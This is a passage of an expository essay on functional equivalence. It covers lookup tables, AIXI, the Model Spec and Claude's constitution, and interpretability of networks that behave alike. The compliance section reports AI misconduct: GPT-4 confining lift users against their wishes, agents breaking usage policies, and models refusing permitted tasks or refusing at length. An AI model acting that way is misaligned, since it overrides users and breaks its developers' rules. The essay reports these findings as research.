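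Two corkscrews of the same design pull corks in the same way, even if their handles are different colours. A corkscrew with two levers works differently from one that you pull straight up. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Polger and Shapiro think that most of the differences between brains that impressed earlier philosophers are like the differences between corkscrews of the same design.

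Polger and Shapiro apply the test to an experiment on ferrets. Researchers redirected signals from the eyes of newborn animals to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and that part began to handle vision. According to a review from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Polger and Shapiro don't accept this as multiple realisation, because they think the rewired region does nothing relevantly different from what the normal visual region does.

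In a related objection, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers tend to describe mental states in less detail than brain states. If "pain" is defined loosely enough to cover both people and octopuses, an equally loose description of their brains might cover both too. And if we described their pain as precisely as we describe their brains, we might find that it also differs between the two species.

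By these standards, most of the successful lobster circuits are probably variants of one mechanism, in which three neurons inhibit each other and fire in turn. Those that lack a connection altogether are harder to classify because their wiring diagram is different. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* uses an updated version of Polger and Shapiro's test and concludes that multiple realisation in living things is less scarce than they suggest.

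Supporters of Putnam might claim only that mental states could have other realisations, even if nobody has found any. Polger and Shapiro reply in *Evidence and Modality* that a claim about what is possible needs evidence too, and should be harder to establish without actual examples. That is a fair demand to make of confident claims about minds nobody has built. It has less force for well-defined tasks. Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, differ in exactly the features that explain how each of them sorts, and people have run both. Polger and Shapiro's doubts are about whether very different systems share psychological states such as pain, and a machine might do the same work as a person without sharing any of those states.

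### A table of every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that matches a person's conversation by a method that involves no thinking. He used it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. A later version, in *The mind as the software of the brain* (1995), is easier to follow. Programmers list everything a judge could type at the start of an hour's conversation and write one sensible reply to each. They then list everything the judge could type next, write replies to all of those, and continue until the hour is up. To keep the character consistent, they answer as Block's Aunt Bubbles would. If the judge asks for an explanation of general relativity, she suggests asking her nephew, the professor.

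The finished machine only looks up the judge's words in its store and prints the reply listed with them. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a juke-box", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He does not require the process to resemble a human one, and thinks that Martians with quite different mechanisms could be intelligent.

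The store would be impossibly large. It must hold a reply to anything the judge might type, including nonsense. If the judge types half of a 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ possibilities. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if a single atom could store a whole conversation, there would be too few atoms once the judge had typed more than 20 words. Block estimates that an hour of talk would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, counting only meaningful sentences.

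The machine would also be too slow. To answer within one second, it could use only information stored within 150,000 kilometres, because light cannot travel farther than that and back in a second. A solid ball of iron with that radius would contain about 10⁵⁴ atoms.

None of this undermines Block's argument, because he was attacking a definition. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, even in a universe with different physical laws. He also suggested that a much smaller table combined with conversational tricks might do as well as most people, because people get bored and misread questions.

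But nobody could build a table that large. A physical system that can handle long, unrestricted conversations therefore has to work out most of its replies from something much smaller than a list of them. The largest language models have trillions of weights, far fewer than 10²⁰⁰, so they can't be tables of this kind.

### What identical behaviour leaves out

When the task is very small, someone could actually build the table and compare it with other mechanisms. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, describe a system with two variables, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input, also 0 or 1. The new x is the old y, the new y is the old x XOR the input, and the output is x. Starting from zeros, with inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, it runs like this:

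| Step | Input | x (output) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | – | 1 | 1 |

Kanai and Ma compare three ways of building it. The first has two memory cells, one for x and one for y, and overwrites them at each step. The second is an "unfolded" copy with no loop. It has separate components for x and y at every step and uses each component once. The third is a table that lists the outputs for every possible series of inputs. A series of four inputs requires 16 entries, and each further input doubles that number. All three give identical outputs for any series of inputs up to a fixed length.

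The systems respond differently when someone interferes with their parts. If an experimenter holds y at 0 in the first system throughout the run above, the outputs become 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The unfolded copy has a separate component for y at each step, so holding only the step-1 component at 0 gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. To get the first system's result, the experimenter has to hold several components at once. The table has nothing that corresponds to y, unless someone has built in a part that plays the same role.

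In earlier work, Kanai and Ma treated systems with the same input-output behaviour as equivalent. They now also require the systems to respond the same way to every permitted intervention on their parts. They want this stricter standard because, under some theories, consciousness requires feedback loops or other internal structure, which a test of behaviour can't detect. They claim only that the loop in this example could matter for consciousness under some theory, not that it does.

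The result depends on which interventions are permitted. If changing all the copies of y together counted as one intervention, most of the difference between the first two systems would disappear. Kanai and Ma restrict the list to interventions that belong to the system's own physical organisation. This restriction seems right for a case as simple as theirs, but people could reasonably disagree about what it allows in a brain or a large neural network.

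### Whether a rock computes everything

The opposite worry is that implementation is too easy. Putnam remarked in passing that everything is an automaton under some description, and in 1988 he developed the idea into an objection to the kind of theory he had once proposed. A rock's atoms are always moving, so at five successive moments it is in five slightly different physical states. If we label the first state (0, 0), the second (0, 1) and the other three (1, 1), the rock has gone through the same values of x and y as the system in the table above. With other labels it could match any other run, including one by a program for a mind. If implementing a computation takes only a mapping from physical states to computational ones, then rocks implement every computation, and saying that a brain or a computer implements one is uninformative.

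David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an implementation must also be able to follow the specification when conditions are different. If the second input had been 0, the two-variable system would have moved to (1, 0) at step 2. Nothing we could do to the rock would reliably put it in a state with that label, because the labels only record what the rock happened to do.

Chalmers saw that this condition was not enough. A rock with a clock and a dial attached has so many distinct states that, for any automaton without inputs, some mapping makes the rock follow it from any starting state. He therefore added that if a computational state consists of x and y, separate parts of the object must correspond to each, and those parts must affect one another as the rules specify. Neither the rock nor the clock and dial have parts that interact in that way.

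In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make this kind of condition more precise. They require a map from low-level states to high-level states and a matching map for interventions. Intervening on the physical system and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm with it.

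One of their examples is a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if those two answers agree. A small neural network can implement this circuit even if no single unit represents "the first two match". If the first two inputs are a and b, one unit holds a − b and another holds b − a, with negative values replaced by 0. Both units hold 0 when the inputs match. Otherwise one holds 1 and the other holds 0, and the map treats either arrangement as "no match". For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the circuit outputs 0. Forcing its first answer to "match" changes the output to 1, and setting these two units to 0 has the corresponding effect on the network.

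This test excludes the rock, but it still leaves some choice about how to describe a machine. Geiger and colleagues give a second circuit that checks the first pair of inputs, then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs without checking the last pair separately. If we redefine the variables, and therefore what counts as an intervention, we can describe this circuit as the first one and still predict its behaviour correctly. Two researchers could therefore agree on all of a machine's wiring but disagree about which algorithm it runs.

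## Two descriptions of an AI and the systems that try to meet them

The specifications so far have covered one task, one rhythm or one mental state at a time. Researchers have also tried to specify a whole AI. One description is a formula that scores every possible agent and defines the ideal AI as the one with the highest score. No program can fully meet this description. The other is a long document in ordinary language about how a chatbot should behave, like those OpenAI and Anthropic have written for their models. Many models partly meet a description of this kind.

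### A formula for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) set out to measure how well an agent achieves goals across many environments. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment rewards the agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did on the previous step. The available reward halves at every step, so the total stays below 1. An agent that alternates between two actions collects all of the available reward, one that acts at random collects half on average, and one that always repeats the same action collects none.

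The agent's overall score combines its results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history |
| μ | An environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward |
| E | All environments that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
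| V(π, μ) | The total reward that π can expect in μ |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen computer, the reference machine |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. A 20-bit environment has a weight of about a millionth, and a 40-bit one about a trillionth. Some weighting is necessary because E is infinite. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. For example, given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10 next, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions but rejects the appeal to simplicity.

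Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it does well in only one fairly complicated environment. The score also doesn't depend on how an agent works inside, so functionally equivalent agents always score the same. Block's table of every conversation, for example, would score as well as a program that worked out the same replies.

### The agent with the highest score

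Hutter had already defined the agent that maximises this score, in 2000, and called it AIXI. It starts by giving each environment the weight 2^(−K). After each step, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to what just happened. Suppose two environments start with weights of 1/8 and 1/32, and assigned the latest observation probabilities of 10% and 90%. Their new weights are 0.0125 and about 0.028, so the second environment goes from a quarter as likely as the first to more than twice as likely. AIXI then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will keep choosing well.

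No computer can do this. To know K, it would have to rule out every program shorter than the shortest one found so far, including programs that are still running and may never stop. That would require solving the halting problem. A computer can keep improving its estimate of K, but it can't always tell when the estimate is final. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call the measure "only asymptotically computable". Even if K were known, the planning would take far too much computation. With 4 possible actions and 10 possible observations, there are 40²⁰, or about 10³², possible sequences for the next 20 steps.

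AIXI is thus an exact specification with no implementation. Some specifications of this type lack even an ideal solution. For example, an agent that earns 1 − 1/t for pressing a button at step t, and nothing if it never presses, has no best policy, because it could always earn more by pressing one step later. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's rewards with other goals, and requires the goal to be continuous in a technical sense to guarantee that a best policy exists.

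### What the approximations give up

Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose each action. Each program must also estimate its future reward, and AIXItl admits it only after finding a proof that it never overestimates. This excludes good programs whose estimates have no short proof. AIXItl runs the admitted programs and follows whichever gives the highest estimate. It is still impractical, because the work for each action grows as t × 2^l. For l = 100, which is about the length of a 12-letter word, a machine that ran 10¹⁸ programs a second would need about 40,000 years per action.

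In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built a version that runs on an ordinary computer. It replaces the set of all programs with a set of trees, each of which predicts the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. One tree might use only the last bit if that was a 1, but the last two bits if it was a 0. There are 458,330 such trees that use at most the last five bits, and many more for longer histories. A method called context-tree weighting averages the predictions of all the trees, giving simpler ones more weight, without handling each one separately. The program plans by sampling some possible futures, a Monte Carlo method, instead of going through them all.

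The same program learned several games from experience, without being given the rules. It played at or near the best possible level in small games such as tic-tac-toe and a simplified form of poker. In a version of Pac-Man where it could see only part of the maze, it learned to find food and avoid ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. The trees also cannot exactly model some very simple environments. For example, a short program can print a 1 at every prime-numbered position and a 0 elsewhere, but no tree with a fixed memory can predict that sequence perfectly.

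Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, starts with any program and tries to improve it rather than searching for the best agent. It spends part of its time looking for a proof that a change to its own code would increase its expected reward, and makes the change if it finds one. But few useful changes to a program can be proved useful in this way. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code and relies on tests instead of proofs. Its score on a benchmark of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%, but passing tests doesn't guarantee that a change is an improvement in general.

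Another approach uses neural networks. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran large numbers of random programs for a limited time and trained networks to predict the programs' output. Larger networks predicted better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence. These networks come with no guarantee, and they cover only the prediction half of AIXI, since they do not choose actions.

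Newer theoretical work varies the mechanism instead. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent called AIQI. AIXI predicts its whole environment, but AIQI predicts only how much reward will follow each action. It rounds that amount down to one of a fixed number of levels, so with ten levels, 0.47 becomes 0.4. Adding levels can make the rounding error arbitrarily small.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), brute-force versions of AIXI would need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence. The practical systems avoid needing so much computing power by doing badly in some environments. Those environments differ from system to system, so two approximations of AIXI may have quite different weaknesses.

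### The choice of reference machine

The formula depends on K, which depends on the reference machine, so changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one environment rewards only going left and another rewards only going right. On one machine, their shortest programs might be 3 and 5 bits long, which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/32, so an agent that always goes left scores higher on this pair than one that always goes right. On a machine where the lengths are reversed, the agent that always goes right scores higher.

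Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any computable agent, one reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score and another gives it nearly the lowest. The choice of machine can also make AIXI itself perform badly. For example, a machine might put 90% of the weight on an environment that gives a total reward of 0.2 for doing nothing and no reward after any other action. The other 10% goes to an environment that also gives 0.2 for doing nothing but gives 1 for exploring. The expected reward for exploring is 10% × 1 = 0.1, which is less than 0.2, so AIXI does nothing. Both environments look the same to an agent that does nothing, so AIXI never finds out which one it is in.

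The choice of machine can greatly change the weight an environment receives. One machine can simulate another with a fixed interpreter program, so switching machines adds at most the interpreter's length to K. Each bit added to K halves the environment's weight, so a 100-bit interpreter can change the weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter had argued in advance that the choice hardly matters, because they expected the interpreter to be short for reasonable machines. One could insist on the simplest possible machine, but researchers have no agreed definition of that.

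Another reply is to change the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can alleviate AIXI's failure to learn. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. In the example above, such an agent would eventually explore. This helps the agent learn, but the ranking still depends on the choice of machine, so the objection succeeds against the claim that Υ ranks all agents objectively. The score still has a definite meaning once someone chooses a machine. Legg and Veness made such a choice when they tested agents in environments generated as random programs in one very simple language.

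### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024) and has revised it several times since. The spec combines broad values with explicit rules and gives each section one of five levels of authority. If two rules conflict, the one at the higher level applies. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues counted 405 rules, 190 of them at the top level (*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, 2026).

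Anthropic's first constitution for its Claude models, from 2023, was a list of short instructions to choose one response over another. Its sources included the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current version is a deliberately loose specification because, according to *Living constitutions* (2026), it emphasises good judgement over rigid rules and gives an argument for every value it contains.

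These texts shape a model only indirectly. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the original form of Anthropic's method, in which a model criticises and rewrites draft answers using principles drawn at random from the constitution. A model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and developers use many such judgements to train the final model. The result therefore depends on both the text and how the judging model interprets each principle.

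An AI can interpret the same rules differently even within one conversation. He and his colleagues told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, and GPT-4 locked them in for their own safety. When told that some time had passed, it eventually let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

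### How well models follow their documents

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so the model complies only if it writes one. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. Researchers had checked every prompt and grading guide, so unclear wording probably explains few of the failures. But GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, older models had been trained under earlier versions of the Model Spec, and the prompts were simple and had no tricks.

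*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers on 2,360 prompts based on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When each company's own model judged how well that company's models followed its document, the scores were 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Many of the prompts were chosen because they were hard, so these scores do not measure how often models comply in everyday use.

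A low score can reflect a model's behavior or a rule's wording, as two of OpenAI's rules show. One required refusals to be about a sentence long and never preachy. This is easy to check, and most models outside OpenAI's GPT series did badly because they refused at length. The other required models to try to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice. Judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording for those failures, and that seems right.

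A rule can be clear and still have little effect. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that 16 models working as agents all did things that their makers' usage policies forbid, in 2% to 79% of runs. However, those policies are mainly for customers, and developers may not have trained the models on them.

The same text can also help one model and harm another. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 400 medical dilemmas, with and without written ethical guidance. Other models scored the answers from 0 to 2. Guidance based on a World Health Organization document was the best option for eight of the ten models, and raised Yi-1.5-34B's score from 1.69 to 1.82. But it lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25, though it hardly changed that model's score on a second set of questions.

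### How models resolve conflicts

The largest study of conflicts is Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models from four companies answered, and another model rated how far each answer favoured each value on a scale from 0 to 6. The answers diverged substantially for more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests.

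These twelve models did not share a specification, so the differences between companies may come from their specifications, their training data or something else. But five were OpenAI models, and Zhang and colleagues had three judges compare those five models' answers with OpenAI's Model Spec. The table gives the majority verdicts for two samples of 1,000 scenarios.

| Verdict on the five answers | Random scenarios | Scenarios where the five disagreed strongly |
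|---|---|---|
| All comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some comply | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| None complies | 1.1% | 5.1% |

When the models disagreed strongly but all complied with the Model Spec, the spec allowed a range of responses. For instance, all five refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways of staying safe. When only some models complied, the others had evidently missed an acceptable answer. When none did, the models may all have failed, or the spec may have contained conflicting requirements.

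The judges were too inconsistent for the middle row to show that missed rules matter much more than loose wording. Pairs of them agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers, and an answer that they found ambiguous counted as a failure. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model refused. One judge approved of the refusal because a conscientious assistant may push back. Another objected because the document lets users transform their own text. Zhang and colleagues checked the judges' disagreements and attribute most of them to different readings of the document, not to mistakes. Some of the apparent failures in the middle row therefore come from the document's loose wording.

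Xie and colleagues argue against inferring defects in a document from how models behave, because models may disagree as a result of their training or agree by chance on a case the text leaves unresolved. They instead used a language model to search the text itself for rules of equal authority that no response could satisfy together. It flagged 13 conflicts, of which they confirmed five by hand. In one, a user asks a model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only code. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, while another requires working code. The search may have missed other conflicts, so five is a minimum.

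### Loose wording or missed rules

The most direct way to separate the two causes is to make the wording more precise and see how much disagreement remains. Berlin and Swanda (2026) did this for content moderation in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. Six models labelled 1,200 real conversations for each of three categories, once with a paragraph-long definition and once with a much more detailed one. The detailed definition of harassment is over 300 lines long. The table shows how often, per 1,000 conversations, four of the models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether someone intended harassment.

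| Model | Paragraph | Detailed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |

Across all three categories, the detailed definitions removed between 81% and 97% of the disagreement between GPT-5.4 and Opus. Berlin and Swanda then checked a sample of the 191 remaining disagreements among the three strongest models. Most of the sampled cases were still ambiguous, with each model citing a different passage of the same definition. By contrast, the smallest model had flagged too much in 93% of its disagreements with Opus, often because it flagged harmful words without applying the exceptions.

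These figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat. Many of the added lines were exclusions, which left fewer conversations to flag and so fewer to disagree about. The samples also contained few positive cases, and agreement between models doesn't prove they are right.

Some apparent disagreement between models is inconsistency within each model. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had models decide which of two answers a written principle favoured. Different models agreed about 73% of the time, but a single model agreed with its own earlier verdict only about 81% of the time. So about 19 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement would occur even if the same model judged twice. The principles were short statements that models had inferred from people's choices, and vaguer wording probably lowers both figures.

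A strong model that can read a specification rarely gets a question wrong when the specification answers it clearly. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered 98.3% of 240 test questions as a constitution required. Relying on what was absorbed in training is harder, which may be why OpenAI's models failed at least 11% of Guo and Wolfe's mostly clear cases.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) offers a rougher check on behaviour without the text. It checks models' choices between two answers against 21 principles. When every relevant principle favoured the same answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the other one 7% to 9% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 did so 8% to 16% of the time. Nobody had told the models to apply those principles, so these choices were not exactly violations.

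The shares of the variation caused by loose wording and by missed rules depend on the model and how it receives the specification. When strong models read a short definition and apply it immediately, loose wording causes most of the variation, probably more than four-fifths. Missed rules account for a larger share when models follow a long document learned in training, but that share can't be measured precisely because the judges disagree. Weaker models miss more rules in both situations.

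Once someone fixes the reference machine, the formula determines AIXI's behaviour except where two actions are equally good, so approximations of AIXI differ almost entirely in how they fall short of it. Until then, the formula is as open to interpretation as the documents are, because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, just as what a principle such as "avoid harm" requires depends on the person or model applying it. Researchers can name the reference machine in one line, but they have no comparably short way to specify the person or model applying a principle.

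## How networks with the same behaviour differ inside

Two networks can give identical outputs, or score equally on a test, and still differ inside. They may differ only in the order of their units, or they may use different methods. A difference in method may show up when someone damages the networks, retrains them or gives them an unfamiliar kind of input.

### Billions of copies of one network

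Consider a network with one input, one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The network then multiplies each result by an outgoing weight and adds them up. With two hidden units, it might compute

3 × tanh(2x) + 5 × tanh(x)

Swapping the two units only changes the order of the sum. Changing the signs of both weights of a unit also leaves the output unchanged, because tanh(−2x) = −tanh(2x), so −3 × tanh(−2x) equals 3 × tanh(2x).

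A network with h hidden units has h! possible orders and 2^h choices of sign, so 2^h × h! sets of weights give the same output. For ten units, that is 1,024 × 3,628,800 = 3,715,891,200. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that a tanh network like this has no other equivalents of the same size if none of its units is redundant.

The small network that sorted two numbers used a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Doubling a ReLU's incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. The same works for any positive factor, so infinitely many sets of weights give a ReLU network the same behaviour.

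Like the XOR programs that flipped their answer twice, these networks add to the number of implementations without adding a new method. They also make networks harder to compare, because two copies of the same network can look unrelated until someone matches up their units.

### Same outputs, different representations

A representation is the pattern of internal activity that encodes an input. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) asked how far a network's outputs determine its representations. They mainly studied networks simple enough to analyse completely, with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function such as tanh or ReLU. For an input x, the hidden layer is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices (tables) of weights.

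Let Q be any matrix with an inverse, Q⁻¹, which undoes its effect. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden layer, but the output stays the same because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁.

Suppose a network has to copy two numbers. In the original version, both layers pass the numbers on unchanged. In the altered version, Q adds three times the second hidden number to the first, and the next layer subtracts the same amount.

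| Input | Hidden layer, original | Hidden layer, altered | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |

Drawn as arrows on a graph, the two hidden patterns are at right angles in the original network but only 18 degrees apart in the altered one. The altered network still tells the two inputs apart perfectly, though someone who saw only the hidden layers might think it treats them as nearly the same.

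Noise in the inputs affects both networks equally, because they compute the same function. If each input has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected squared error summed over the two outputs is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 for both networks.

Noise in the weights affects the two networks differently. The hidden activity multiplies any error in an outgoing weight, and the outgoing weights multiply any error in an incoming one. In this example, errors of standard deviation s in every weight give an expected squared error in the output of about s² × (H + W), averaged over the two inputs, where H is the sum of the squares of the hidden values in the table and W is the sum of the squares of the outgoing weights. H + W is 2 + 2 = 4 for the original network and 11 + 11 = 22 for the altered one. With s = 0.1, the expected squared errors are about 0.04 and 0.22.

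Braun and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. Robustness to input noise depends only on the function the network computes, so it barely constrains the hidden representation. Good performance on new data barely constrains it either. But in all the networks that best withstand noise in their weights, the hidden patterns must have the same similarities to one another. The patterns can differ between these networks only by rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific, because the training data determine the similarities.

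Without that constraint, they could arrange the hidden patterns of a correct network in the shape of an elephant. They did something similar with a ReLU network that recognised handwritten digits, without changing its answers on any training image.

No complete theory exists for ReLU networks, so Braun and colleagues ran experiments on them. They rescaled some units, added others with outgoing weights of zero, and duplicated others while halving the outgoing weights of both copies. None of this changed the outputs, but noise in the weights degraded the altered networks faster than the original. Duplication did the least harm, because the errors in the two copies partly cancel.

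These results give reason for caution when comparing networks with each other or with brains. Researchers often infer that two systems process information similarly if activity in one predicts activity in the other. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, how well one network's activity predicted the other's depended mainly on whether the representations were task-specific, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

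### Adding on a clock

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods that small transformers learned for doing this with 59 numbers instead of 12.

Both methods start by placing the numbers around a circle. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The Clock method adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of 1. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, so to add two angles it has to multiply these values, using rules such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The transformer's attention makes this multiplication possible.

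The Pizza method instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers and doubles its angle. For 2 and 3, at 60 and 90 degrees, the midpoint is at 75 degrees. Doubling that gives 150 degrees, the position of 5. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15 degrees, which doubles to 30, the position of 1. The network can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLUs can compute absolute values.

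The Pizza method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have a different sum from 2 and 8, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The method is also unreliable for pairs that are nearly opposite. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one Pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, and with all six it got 100%.

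To see what determines the method, the researchers varied the strength of attention from zero (the network weights all tokens equally) to its normal level. Networks with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza method, and those with strong attention tended to learn the Clock method. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher level of attention. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of deeper ones, passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles.

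Later researchers have disputed whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, 11 is the only whole number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In the networks, each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together pick out one.

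Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues then examined the original Clock and Pizza networks and hundreds of new ones in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). In both kinds, the first layer's activity formed the disc of midpoints expected from the Pizza method, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side, produced a torus (the surface of a doughnut) instead of a disc. They place this design in the same family because flattening the torus in a particular way gives the disc.

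This is good evidence that people overstated the contrast between Clock and Pizza, but it does not mean that the networks are identical. In the original experiments, the Pizza network's confidence in the right answer depended heavily on the distance between the two numbers, and the Clock network's much less so. The new analysis also assumes that each first-layer unit responds to a simple sum of two waves, which may not hold for the networks that Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. As with the versions of merge sort, people can disagree about whether these are one algorithm.

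Networks that use the same general scheme can still differ in the details. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three hand-designed networks, built from different combinations of square and cosine waves, all approach perfect accuracy on modular addition as their hidden layers grow.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Feucht and colleagues of Llama-3.1-8B, a larger language model from Meta. To answer questions such as which month is six months after August, the model uses the same base-10 addition mechanism as for ordinary sums, even though it has circular representations of months that researchers expected it to use. It adds 8 and 6 to get 14, which it then has to convert to February. The Clock and Pizza networks are also transformers, so the difference probably comes from what Llama had already learned, since a network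 trained only on modular addition has no ordinary addition mechanism to reuse.

### Two circuits in one language model

A circuit is a part of a network that can produce a given behaviour on its own. Researchers have usually looked for a single circuit for each task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether each task has only one, mainly using the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In their main task, the model completes sentences such as "Then Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to". The model is right if it gives "Anna" a higher probability than "Tom".

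They divided the model into about 32,500 connections between its parts. They then used a search program to look for a small set of connections that could do the task when all the others carried only zeros. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
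| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Together, the two circuits contain 2,351 distinct connections, and 96 of these (4.1%) are in both. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

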